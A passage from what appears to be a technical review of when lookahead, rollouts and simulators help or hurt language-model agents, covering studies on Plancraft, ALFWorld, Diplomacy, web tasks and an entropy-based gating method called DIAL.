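Li and colleagues suggest that rollouts can make matters worse when the model already misunderstands the situation, because the same model continues the rollouts and its errors build up. This is plausible, but they did not test it on Plancraft, and they leave experiments on rollout noise and search depth to future work. They also write that results were stable for horizons between 3 and 10 steps, but they give no figures.

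Their single-step data can't show where lookahead did harm either. They judged whether lookahead had helped at a step by comparing the chosen action's rollout score with the base action's. The chosen action has the highest score by definition, so it can never score lower than the base action, and harm shows up only in the success rate of whole episodes.

Plancraft's structure suggests several possible causes. The crafting screen has 46 slots, and each action must name a source slot, a target slot and a quantity. A misplaced item can spoil a recipe, so two actions that look almost alike can have very different results. Episodes last up to 30 steps, so three-step rollouts will often leave every candidate tied at zero, as described earlier.

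Ties can be common even when the agent could finish the item in a few actions. Suppose the right action leads to the finished item in only 20% of rollouts, because a weak model also has to get the next two actions right. All five rollouts would then fail 33% of the time (0.8^5), and the right action would score zero like the others.

A tie is especially dangerous if one of the candidates ends the episode. Plancraft offers an optional action that declares the task impossible and stops at once, because 17% of its tasks are impossible. An agent that picks this action in a tie would fail the task if it was solvable. Dagan and colleagues found that adding the action made models give up on tasks they could have solved. With recipe lookup available, success on solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12% for Llama 8B and from 30% to 20% for Qwen3 30B.

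Li and colleagues don't say whether their agent had this option, and their setup may differ from the original in other ways. In the original tests, Llama 8B completed 4% of tasks with the basic actions and 22% when it could look up recipes. With the selective lookahead methods, a model of the same family and size completed 21.5% to 27.0%.

A few changes to the experiment would help to separate the possible causes:

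| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad choices in ties | Keep the base action whenever it ties for the highest score | The loss disappears |
| Rewards beyond the horizon | Run every rollout to the end of the episode | The loss shrinks, although more three-step rollouts don't help |
| Too few rollouts | Run 50 rollouts per candidate instead of 5 | The loss shrinks at the same horizon |
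| Weak play after the first action | Let a reliable planner finish each rollout | The loss shrinks although the candidates stay the same |
| Poor candidate actions | Pick one of the five candidates at random | Random choice does about as badly as lookahead |
| Missing context in the simulation | Give the simulated agent the live agent's full history | The loss shrinks at the same horizon |

The tie experiment should come first, because it takes little compute and because running longer rollouts, or more of them, also reduces ties. Crafting involves no chance, so extra rollouts can help only because the model samples different actions after the first.

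A more direct approach is to check each action against a planner. Dagan and colleagues provide one that searches for a sequence of recipes leading from the current materials to the goal. Running it before and after each lookahead choice would show which choices made the task impossible and which only wasted steps.

### An agent that scores its own predictions

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, used a planner in this way in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. Their agent is also closer to one that people could deploy, because the language model does every step itself. It samples eight actions, keeps the four most frequent distinct ones, writes what it expects to see after each, and rates each from 1 to 9. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

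Over 134 games, this one-step lookahead raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 74.6% to 90.3%. For Gemma-4-31B, the rate went from 77.6% to 76.9%, a difference of one game. Chen and Chen also tested a version in which the model rated its candidate actions without predicting anything:

| Model | First choice | Ratings only | Ratings with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.6 | 81.3 | 90.3 |
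| Gemma-4-31B | 77.6 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Gemma won nine fewer games when it chose by its ratings than when it took its first choice. Adding predictions won back eight of the nine, so comparing only the first and last columns would show a difference of one game and hide both effects. However, the results come from a single run. The nine-game loss from ratings alone is 6.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about five points if the two sets of games are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. Qwen's overall gain of 15.7 points is more than three standard errors.

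Much of the gain seems to have come from showing Qwen its own earlier observations again, so that it went back to the same places less often. When Chen and Chen replaced the predictions with notes that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each location, Qwen still won 87.3% of games. The gain also doesn't show that Qwen predicted well. When a prediction placed the target object somewhere the agent hadn't looked, and the agent went there, it found the object only 32% of the time.

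Results on single choices support this explanation. In 1,590 test situations, Qwen picked the best of four actions 85.3% of the time without predictions and 85.2% with them. Gemma's accuracy was 85.3% in both cases. An agent that already keeps good track of what it has seen may therefore gain less from this kind of lookahead.

### Gains and losses across studies

Other studies also compare success rates with and without lookahead. WebDreamer, the web agent whose design Chen and Chen adapted, raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26% to 37%. The table sorts the interactive tasks by gain and includes the results of Wang and colleagues described earlier.

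| Task | Study and agent | What scored the lookahead | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plancraft | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Environment's score after three steps | −7.0 |
| ALFWorld | Chen and Chen, Gemma-4-31B | The model's own ratings | −0.7 |
| Three sets of graph questions | Wang and colleagues, average of four models | Step scores added over two steps | +5.1 to +6.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | WebDreamer, GPT-4o | The model's own ratings | +11.0 |
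| ALFWorld | Chen and Chen, Qwen3.8-27B | The model's own ratings | +15.7 |
| ALFWorld | Wang and colleagues, tree search | A language model judging simulated paths | +16.5 |
| APPS | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Test cases | +19.0 |
| FEVER | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | The correct answer | +22.8 or +62.8 |
| TextWorldExpress | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Environment's score after three steps | +31.8 |
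| WebShop | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Final reward | +35.8 |
| HotpotQA | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | The correct answer | +48.0 |

The five largest gains all came from agents that could read the environment's score or run its tests. Agents that relied on a language model's judgment gained at most 16.5 points. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern suggests that access to the true score explains a good part of the largest gains.

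Many results for web agents can't go into this table because they compare one search with another. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) reports that its method completed 32.7% of tasks with GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, where agents work with images of web pages as well as text. An earlier tree search by Jing Yu Koh and colleagues completed 26.4% with the same model. *WebOperator* (2025), also using GPT-4o, completed 42.7% of tasks on a related benchmark, WebArena, with a search budget of 10 steps and 54.6% with 20. A larger search helped in this range, but that comparison doesn't measure the lookahead gain.

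*ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison, but it measures the quality of the result instead of success. Its agents used GPT-4o to build prediction models for 15 data-science competitions, often in more than 20 steps. One agent chose its steps without search, and another used tree search with a language model scoring unfinished work. As the work grew longer, those scores became inconsistent, and the search began selecting failed branches over successful ones.

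Even so, this search may have been better than none. An improved search that split the task into parts ranked 16.5 percentile points higher on the competition leaderboards than the agent without search, and 9.9 points higher than the first search. If both figures are differences between the same medians, the first search still beat no search by about 6.6 points. A flawed score can greatly reduce the benefit of a search without making the result worse than the base policy's.

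### Searching through written reasoning

Search can also lower accuracy on questions that involve no environment. *MAXS* (2026) compares three ways for MiMo-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, to answer mathematics and science questions. The model either writes out its reasoning once, explores several lines of reasoning (tree of thoughts), or uses Monte Carlo tree search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

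| Question set | Reasoning written once | Tree of thoughts | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 77.2 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 | 43.0 | 26.6 |
| EMMA | 33.3 | 39.3 | 29.0 |
| TheoremQA | 46.9 | 59.3 | 40.5 |
| MATH | 65.7 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Average | 52.9 | 57.0 | 48.8 |

Monte Carlo tree search lowered accuracy on four of the five sets, including a 15-point drop on OlympiadBench, but raised it by 7 points on MATH. It used about 3,700 times as many tokens as writing the reasoning once. Tree of thoughts used about 2,400 times as many and raised average accuracy by 4 points.

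The model was the same throughout, so the weak average for Monte Carlo tree search doesn't mean that search in general harms this model. The searches were also baselines for the paper's own method, and researchers may tune baselines less carefully than their own methods. The mixed results across question sets matter more than the averages, because a team that tested Monte Carlo tree search only on MATH would have reported a clear gain.

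### Why there is no general rate

One loss in four tasks with truncated rollouts is a rate of 25%, but four tasks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all agent tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 81%. Li and colleagues instead chose their six tasks to cover a wide range of situations, so the share of losses depends partly on their choice. Researchers who introduce a new search method, by contrast, have an incentive to choose tasks on which it works.

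The results depend on the model as much as on the task. In ALFWorld, the same procedure raised Qwen's success rate by 15.7 points and made no difference to Gemma's. Counting by task would hide this difference by treating ALFWorld as a single case, and counting each pair of task and model would give the most weight to the benchmarks researchers use most.

Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. Li and colleagues' three models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, and the web results come from GPT-4o. The newest models, in Chen and Chen's study, have about 30 billion parameters, and Qwen ran with its extended reasoning switched off. A model that reasons at length before it acts may already consider the consequences of its options, so an external search might add less. Its better judgment could also make the scores more reliable.

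*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing stronger models. Most models did worse on average when they could consult an exact simulator, but the GPT-5 family was an exception. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 with and without scored rollouts.

Finally, most experiments are too small to detect moderate harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 30% to 23%, a study needs about 600 independent episodes for each policy. With 134 games and success rates near 75%, as in ALFWorld, success must fall by about 15 points for a study to have the same chance of detecting it. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect a loss as large as the one on Plancraft, which may partly explain why few losses are reported.

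## Does an accurate simulator prevent the losses?

The Atari agents and the Plancraft agent searched in exact copies of their environments and still did worse with lookahead. In both cases the agents chose actions by score, so scoring errors may have caused the losses. Language-model agents can also use a simulator without scores, by trying an action in it, looking at the result and then deciding what to do. With an exact simulator, this method has no prediction or scoring errors, but it can still lower the success rate.

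### Nine models with an exact simulator

Qian and colleagues gave nine vision-language models, which read images as well as text, a tool that ran their proposed moves in a copy of the current environment and returned up to three images of the result. The models had four tasks:

- **FrozenLake.** Cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole.
- **Navigation.** Find a target in a building seen from a first-person view.
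- **PrimitiveSkill.** Move objects with a robot arm.
- **Sokoban.** Push boxes onto marked squares.

On each turn, the model either simulated or carried out up to three moves, and an episode lasted at most 15 turns. In one condition the models weren't told about the simulator, in another its use was optional, and in a third the instructions required them to simulate before acting. The published percentages imply 684 episodes per model in each condition. The table gives success rates over all four tasks, in percent, and how often the models used the simulator when it was optional.

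| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes with at least one optional simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | over 99 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
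| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

With the optional simulator, average success fell for six models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Of the 36 combinations of model and task, 21 got worse, 10 got better and 5 did not change. Each model faced the same episodes with and without the simulator, so we can estimate the standard errors from the number of outcomes that changed in each direction. Llama-4-Maverick's loss of eight points is almost four standard errors, and the losses of GPT-4o-mini and the two larger Qwen models are between two and three. The small gains of the two GPT-5 models could easily be due to chance.

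When simulation was compulsory, all nine averages fell, and the mean over the models dropped from 37% to 22%.

### Simulations that use up turns

Good's argument that evidence cannot hurt an agent that reasons correctly assumes that gathering the evidence uses up no resources. In the algorithm that Qian and colleagues describe, however, every simulation takes one of the 15 turns. When simulation was compulsory, episodes averaged 12.7 turns, of which 8.1 were simulations. That left 4.6 turns for real moves, compared with 8.6 without a simulator. In Navigation, GPT-4o-mini used about 14 of its 14.7 turns for simulation, which left less than one turn on average to walk to the target, and its success rate fell from 26% to 5%.

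Qian and colleagues report that episodes averaged 8.6 turns without the simulator, 9.8 when its use was optional and 12.7 when it was compulsory. These figures don't support their claim that the number of steps did not differ meaningfully between conditions and was therefore not a main cause of the losses. The totals also don't separate simulations from real moves. Much of the steep fall in success in the compulsory condition may come from agents running out of turns. An experiment that limited only the real moves could test this.

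The turn limit explains less of the loss in the optional condition, where the models ran an average of 1.8 simulations per episode and still had about eight turns for real moves.

GPT-5 succeeded in 91% of FrozenLake episodes when simulation was compulsory, compared with 77% when it wasn't. The task suits simulation because falling into a hole ends the episode, and a short simulation can reveal the danger. GPT-5 needed only 1.7 simulations per episode, so it had enough turns left to reach the goal. With 64 episodes, the gain is a little more than two standard errors.

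### How the models misused the results

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's attempts with and without the simulator and name the main reason the outcomes differed. GPT-4o's answer matched a human's in 49 of 60 cases. The most common problems were action loops, in which the model repeated the same moves, and over-planning, in which it kept revising its plan without making progress. Models also misread simulated results or lost track of the goal. Some simulated only one possible future, which can show that a plan fails but not whether another is better.

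These explanations are plausible, but many outcomes changed without the model simulating anything. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only one of 300 Navigation episodes, yet 46 episodes went from failure to success and 47 from success to failure. The instructions for the simulator make the prompt longer, and a small difference early in an episode can lead to a different path through the building. If GPT-4o had to explain such cases too, it would have attributed the changed outcomes to a simulator that the model never used.

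Random changes largely average out, but an effect of the longer prompt would not. GPT-4o, for example, lost five points on PrimitiveSkill even though it used the simulator in only 13% of episodes. A test with the same instructions and a simulator that returns no result would show how much of the loss comes from the prompt.

Episodes with more simulations also had lower success rates, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures. A model may simulate more often because it is already stuck, and a failing episode lasts longer, which gives the model more chances to simulate. The compulsory condition is better evidence of causation because the researchers imposed the simulations, but it can't separate the effect of misleading or distracting results from the effect of lost turns.

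### Simulated pictures

The same study tested the nine models on multiple-choice questions about images, mostly about where objects are in space. For these questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video model that generated new images from the tested model's written requests. The images sometimes contained visible errors, and a vague request could produce an ambiguous scene.

Yet access to this much less reliable simulator changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point for every model. This is weak evidence for six of the nine models, because they used the simulator on 1.2% of questions or fewer. The two Llama models used it on more than a third of questions, and their averages stayed the same. When the models were required to use the simulator, all nine did so on nearly every question. Accuracy then fell by one point or less for seven models, by two for another and by four for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

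So requiring the use of a flawed simulator did far less damage here than requiring an exact one did in the agent tasks. Lost turns would explain the difference, since a question needs only one answer and simulating first doesn't use up the turn needed to give it. The models may also have made little use of the generated images.

### Exact predictions that stop too early

When an agent picks actions by score, an exact simulator does not fix a planning horizon that is too short. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) showed this on 16 tasks with a simulated robot arm. The planner tried many five-step sequences of movements and scored each by how close it came to a target state. It carried out the first movements of the best sequence and then planned again.

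With the real simulator and the true distances, the robot succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. With a learned simulator, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so perfect prediction raised the success rate by about one percentage point. The distance score was the bigger problem, because the right movements don't always bring the robot closer to the target at first. For example, a gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it.

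These figures compare near targets with distant ones, so they don't measure the gain from lookahead. In another experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues had a trained robot policy propose eight actions and used the learned simulator to choose among them. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks, so lookahead can also help when the simulator is inexact.

### How a small error grows

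A learned simulator usually predicts one step at a time. For a longer rollout, the program feeds each predicted state back in as the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose a simulator predicts the position of a moving object, and each prediction adds an error of 1 centimeter. Suppose also that the environment magnifies differences, so that two objects starting 1 centimeter apart are 1.2 centimeters apart one step later. In the worst case, where all the errors point the same way, the rollout goes as follows:

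1. After one step, the predicted position is off by 1 centimeter.
2. The second prediction starts from this wrong position. The old error grows to 1.2 centimeters, and the new prediction adds 1 centimeter, for a total of 2.2.
3. On the third step, the 2.2 centimeters grow to 2.64, and the new error brings the total to 3.64.

If ε is the error added at each step and L is the factor by which the environment magnifies differences, the error after H steps is at most

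ε (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

For large H this is close to εL^H/(L − 1), the growth rate given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The magnification factor matters a great deal:

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

With L = 1.2, a simulator with half the one-step error accumulates 26 centimeters of error after about 13 steps instead of 10. A large improvement in one-step accuracy may therefore extend the useful horizon only slightly. With L = 0.8, the environment shrinks old errors, and the total never exceeds 5 centimeters.

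The formula assumes the same limit on the error added at each step, which may be too optimistic because a simulator trained only on real states may be less accurate when it starts from its own slightly wrong predictions during a rollout. Asadi, Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) by training a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions directly. Alrasheed and colleagues instead trained their simulator on rollouts of its own predictions. Training on five steps instead of one doubled the number of steps over which it ranked actions reliably, from five to ten, but training on up to twenty steps did not increase it further.

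A simulator's measured error doesn't always grow exponentially as it predicts further ahead. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found exponential growth in one learned simulator, but much slower growth in three others. In one task the error fell, probably because a spinning object came to rest and became easier to predict. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared a simulator's error with the error of assuming that nothing moves. The simulator's error was 7% as large after one planning step and 19% as large after 15. Its absolute error probably grew faster than these percentages suggest, because assuming that nothing moves also becomes less accurate over time. Still, the simulator remained useful well beyond the five steps its planner used.

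If the simulator makes the same mistakes in every rollout, these errors are a form of bias, and the optimizer's curse applies to them.

### Opponents who don't behave as predicted

Knowing the rules exactly is not enough to predict the outcome when other people also influence it. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for supply centers on a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Once the orders are revealed, a program can calculate the next board exactly, but a player who is still planning doesn't know the other six sets of orders.

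Ni and colleagues tested language models as simulators, giving them either all players' orders or only the agent's own. A small model trained on 320,000 recorded turns predicted the whole next board correctly 88% of the time with all the orders and 25% of the time with only the agent's. In the phases where units move and fight, its accuracy with only the agent's orders was 2%. The model had learned the rules but still couldn't predict the opponents' orders. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 320,000 turns had raised accuracy by 40 points when the model was given all the orders, but by only nine when it was given just the agent's.

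Errors also grew faster during a rollout when the model didn't receive the other players' orders. The same type of model, trained on 20,000 turns, scored 92 out of 100 for the positions of individual units and centers after five steps when it received everyone's orders, and 55 when it received only the agent's. When each step started from the true board instead of the predicted one, the scores were 98 and 86.

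The researchers then had an agent play ten phases from each of 500 starting boards. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers as it started with. It succeeded 65% of the time when it played in the real game program. The table shows its success rate when a language model simulated the game, and when the researchers replayed the orders from those simulated games in the real program.

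| Simulator | Own orders only: simulated (%) | Own orders only: replayed (%) | All orders: simulated (%) | All orders: replayed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.8 | 41.2 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 42.2 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0 | 38.0 | 18.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 41.4 |

When given only the agent's orders, three of the four simulators greatly overestimated the agent's success. The agent followed the same policy in the simulator as in the real game, so the simulated game must have been too easy. The optimizer's curse can't explain the overestimate, because the agent did not choose among several simulated plans.

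The replayed results exaggerate how much lookahead would harm an agent that uses it at every step. A replayed plan fixes ten phases of orders in advance, while an agent that plays directly can respond to each new board. Some replayed orders became illegal because the real board had developed differently. The best replayed plans succeeded only 51% of the time, although their simulator had received everyone's orders.

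A second experiment used lookahead more as an agent normally would. In each movement phase, the agent considered up to ten sets of orders, including its usual choice. The language model predicted the next board for each, and the agent chose the set with the most predicted supply centers, counting a small bonus for surviving units. When the model was given the opponents' orders, the agent gained more centers as the number of candidates increased. With ten candidates, the model trained on 320,000 turns was nearly as useful as the real game program. When the model was given only the agent's orders, lookahead had almost no benefit.

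In that case, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 32, but the actual gain did not. The agent was finding orders whose gain the model overestimated. The agent still did about as well as it would have with its usual choice, so lookahead mostly wasted computation.

One reason it helped so little is that a candidate could look better just because the model had predicted different moves for the opponents. Ni and colleagues looked at changes to the agent's orders that made no difference to the true next board. The two Qwen models still predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases without the opponents' orders, and in 33% and 29% with them.

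### Longer procedures on a computer

Agents that use websites and desktop programs often have no exact simulator, so some use a language model to predict what a click will do. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models do this. Given a web page and an action, the models chose the true next page over a similar one 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to write out a complete procedure, another language model rated only 50% to 65% of their plans as agreeing with instructions for the software.

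Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict single steps well but fail over long procedures. These two tests are weak evidence for that, because guessing would score 50% on the first and the second used only 40 tasks. A plan can also fail because the model doesn't know where a menu item is, even if errors don't build up from step to step. When the models could read relevant tutorials, 85% to 95% of their plans agreed with the instructions, which suggests that missing knowledge was a large part of the problem.

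Their experiments with different horizons are more informative. WebDreamer, which simulates without tutorials, improved at first but became less successful when it simulated more than two steps ahead. R-WoM, Mei and colleagues' method, uses retrieved tutorials in its simulation, and its success peaked at about three steps and then also declined. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) varies the horizon during the task instead of fixing it in advance.

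On tasks with official tutorials, WebDreamer beat an agent without simulation in all six comparisons, by 1 to 3 percentage points. On desktop tasks without tutorials, it did 1.4 points worse with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, and half a point better with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With about 276 tasks, the standard error of each difference is around four points, so these results don't establish that simulation lowered the success rate.

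R-WoM did better than the agent without simulation in all nine comparisons, by 3.5 to 11 points. It also beat an agent that read the tutorials but did not simulate, so the tutorials alone don't explain its results. But its lead over WebDreamer may not be due only to more accurate simulation, because R-WoM also ranks the candidate actions against each other, while WebDreamer scores each one separately. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reaches a less favorable conclusion about simulation for agents that already have tutorials.

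## Can an agent tell in advance when lookahead will hurt?

A gate, which determines at each step whether the agent looks ahead, could prevent losses by turning lookahead off where it hurts. A perfect gate would never lower the success rate, and on a task where lookahead helps in some states and hurts in others, it would beat both always looking ahead and never looking ahead. But the decision has to be made before any rollouts run, so it must be based on some measurement of the current state that predicts whether they will help.

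### Looking ahead when unsure

Most gates measure how unsure the language model is and look ahead when it is unsure. A common measure is token entropy. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability p. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over all possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.24 bits.

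*LLMs for Game Theory* (2026) describes a game-playing program that retrieves more examples when entropy is high. Some training methods also use entropy to decide where to take extra samples. *TreeRL* (2025) branches at the tokens with the highest entropy, and *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) uses changes in entropy after the model calls a tool.

The rule relies on an unsure model being more likely to be wrong, which *LLMs for Game Theory* supports by correlating entropy with the quality of the model's moves in 500 board positions. But a gate has to predict whether the action that lookahead picks will be better than the base action, and a model can be very unsure in a state where rollouts don't help.

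### A correlation that changes sign

Li and colleagues tested the rule directly by measuring token entropy and the apparent benefit of lookahead in many individual states. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if lookahead tends to help more when entropy is higher.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
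| FEVER | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
| APPS | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| TextWorldExpress | −0.290 | – | – |
| Plancraft | −0.016 | – | −0.176 |

The dashes mark cases where the data vary too little to calculate a correlation. The usual rule has the right sign for all three models only on WebShop. On HotpotQA, FEVER and APPS, the correlation is significantly positive for one model and significantly negative for another. On FEVER, a gate that triggers lookahead at high entropy would select the more promising states with Llama but the less promising ones with Phi.

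A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so differences in how the models spread their probabilities cannot explain the reversals. The paper's appendix gives different figures for Phi on APPS (−0.129) and Llama on Plancraft (−0.041), but none of the reversals depends on these two figures.

A negative correlation means only that lookahead helps less at high entropy, not that it does harm. For Qwen, the correlation is negative on HotpotQA, FEVER and TextWorldExpress, yet constant lookahead raised its success rate by more than 20 points on each. On Plancraft, where lookahead lowered the success rate, the correlation is close to zero.

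### Two kinds of uncertainty

Li and colleagues explain the reversals by dividing states into two kinds. In the first, the model's uncertainty arises because several options could work. A programmer choosing between two algorithms can run both and keep the one that passes the tests, so in these states rollouts can help more when uncertainty is higher. In the second, the uncertainty arises because the model lacks information or has misinterpreted the situation. For example, simulating five guesses about where a person was born won't reveal which is correct. The rollouts start from the same gaps or errors and may make things worse.

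In the model, the benefit of lookahead is βH on average in states of the first kind and −αH in states of the second kind, where α and β are positive. If a share q of the states is of the second kind, the overall relationship between entropy and benefit is roughly

ρ ≈ β − (α + β)q.

This is zero when q = β/(α + β), positive when q is smaller and negative when q is larger. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, for example, the sign changes when a third of the states are of the second kind. The value of q depends on the language model as well as the task, because one model may know a fact that another has to look up. The formula can therefore account for a reversal when only the language model changes.

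However, it can account for almost any result. Li and colleagues define the second kind of state by its negative slope, whatever the cause, so any observed correlation between −α and β fits some value of q, and nobody measures q independently. The claim that missing information causes the negative slope is more specific, and an experiment could refute it.

The equations also imply that, if average entropy is the same in both kinds of state, the average benefit of lookahead is the average entropy times β − (α + β)q. The benefit should then have the same sign as the correlation, but Qwen gained a lot on three tasks with negative correlations. Adding a constant benefit to each kind of state would remove the contradiction, but the model would then describe how the benefit changes with entropy without predicting where lookahead hurts.

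Missing information is also unlikely to explain the loss on Plancraft. Dagan and colleagues designed the task so that the agent sees its whole inventory and every action has a predictable effect, though a model may still not know the recipes.

### Taking evidence away and adding it

In the most direct test of the explanation, Li and colleagues changed how much information the agent could get. They made two versions of HotpotQA for Qwen, one in which the agent could retrieve only a small set of passages and one in which the prompt already contained the passages needed for the answer. If missing information causes the negative slope, the correlation between entropy and benefit should fall in the first version and rise in the second.

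| Version of HotpotQA | Success without lookahead (%) | Correlation of benefit with entropy | Correlation of benefit with step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence | 44.0 | +0.119 | −0.608 |
| Original | 49.0 | −0.041 | −0.494 |
| Evidence supplied | 82.0 | +0.311 | −0.147 |

Supplying evidence raised the correlation, as predicted. Removing evidence should have lowered it but also raised it, from −0.041 to +0.119. Li and colleagues instead emphasize that entropy predicts the benefit best when evidence is plentiful, and the step number predicts it best when evidence is scarce. That fits a looser version of their idea, in which the useful measurement depends on the information available, but it doesn't support the formula.

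The starting correlation is also uncertain. For the same model on the original task, it is −0.041 here but −0.327 in the main results. A further analysis fits −0.041 better. On new HotpotQA states, entropy alone ranked a state where lookahead seemed to help above one where it didn't 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If the main correlation used the same yes-or-no labels, −0.327 would imply 31% or lower.

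A second test compares early and late steps. As an episode goes on, the agent settles the choices it can, so more of the remaining uncertainty should come from missing information, and the correlation should fall. The table gives the results for Qwen.

| Task | All steps | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.327 | −0.176 | −0.437 |
| WebShop | +0.133 | +0.285 | −0.006 |
| APPS | +0.317 | +0.102 | −0.144 |
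| TextWorldExpress | −0.290 | +0.161 | +0.008 |
| FEVER | −0.119 | +0.054 | +0.078 |

The correlation fell on four of the five tasks, which favors the explanation. But on TextWorldExpress and FEVER it is negative over all steps and slightly positive within each half, so the negative figure must come from differences between early and late steps. On FEVER, most useful rollouts come in the first steps. If entropy is higher later, it will seem to predict a low benefit even though it is a poor guide to the benefit at any particular step. For these two tasks, an effect of time explains the negative sign just as well as a second kind of uncertainty does.

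### How DIAL learns a gate

Since the direction isn't known in advance, Li and colleagues propose learning it from data for each combination of task and language model. Their method is called DIAL, for Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning, and works as follows:

1. **Explore at random.** The agent plays 50 episodes and looks ahead at each step with probability 0.5. If it explored only when entropy was high, the data would not show what happens at low entropy.
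2. **Label each lookahead.** From the same saved state, the program compares the action that lookahead picked with the base action. The label is 1 if the picked action scored higher and 0 otherwise.
3. **Describe each state in numbers.** Five features are the same for every task: the step number, the token entropy, the amount of evidence collected, the number of available actions, and whether the proposed action would end the episode. A language model then reads a summary of the data and writes code for five more.
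4. **Fit the gate.** A logistic regression turns the features x into a probability that lookahead will help:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

The agent looks ahead when P is above 50%. The fitting procedure penalizes large weights w, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The sign of each remaining weight shows whether P rises or falls as that feature increases. Suppose b = 0.3 and the only remaining feature is the step number, measured in standard deviations from its average, with a weight of −1.2. At an average step, P is 57%, so the agent looks ahead. One standard deviation later, P is 29%, so it acts at once.

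The finished gate needs no extra calls to the language model, whereas one competing gate needs five votes from the model at every step. On the four tasks with enough data, a combination of features ranked pairs of states correctly 74% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% to 56% for entropy alone.

Li and colleagues state as a theorem that no gate based on uncertainty alone can match or beat the base policy in every setting. As worded, this is false, because a gate that never looks ahead always matches the base policy. The argument does apply to a gate whose decisions depend on uncertainty and follow the same rule in every setting. A rule fitted separately to each task and model could account for whether higher entropy favors or disfavors lookahead there, although entropy would often be a weak predictor.

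### What the gate achieved

DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model when compared with six gates that use a fixed rule or a fixed budget. Its main advantage over constant lookahead was that it used fewer tokens. On WebShop, it reached a 43.8% success rate with less than half the tokens, while constant lookahead reached 43.0%. On the other four tasks where lookahead helped Qwen, DIAL succeeded less often than constant lookahead, by 0.3 points on TextWorldExpress, 1.8 on HotpotQA, 6.5 on APPS and at least 10 on FEVER. If the gate had found many states where lookahead does harm, skipping lookahead there should have raised the success rate clearly above that of constant lookahead, but this didn't happen on any task where lookahead helped.

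Li and colleagues reversed the sign of every weight in the fitted gates to test how much the direction matters. The last column compares the reversed gate with an agent that never looks ahead.

| Task | DIAL (%) | Weights reversed (%) | Change (points) | Reversed gate minus no lookahead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 95.2 | 58.2 | −37.0 | +9.2 |
| FEVER | 49.8 | 13.0 | −36.8 | −24.0 |
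| WebShop | 43.8 | 20.6 | −23.2 | +13.4 |
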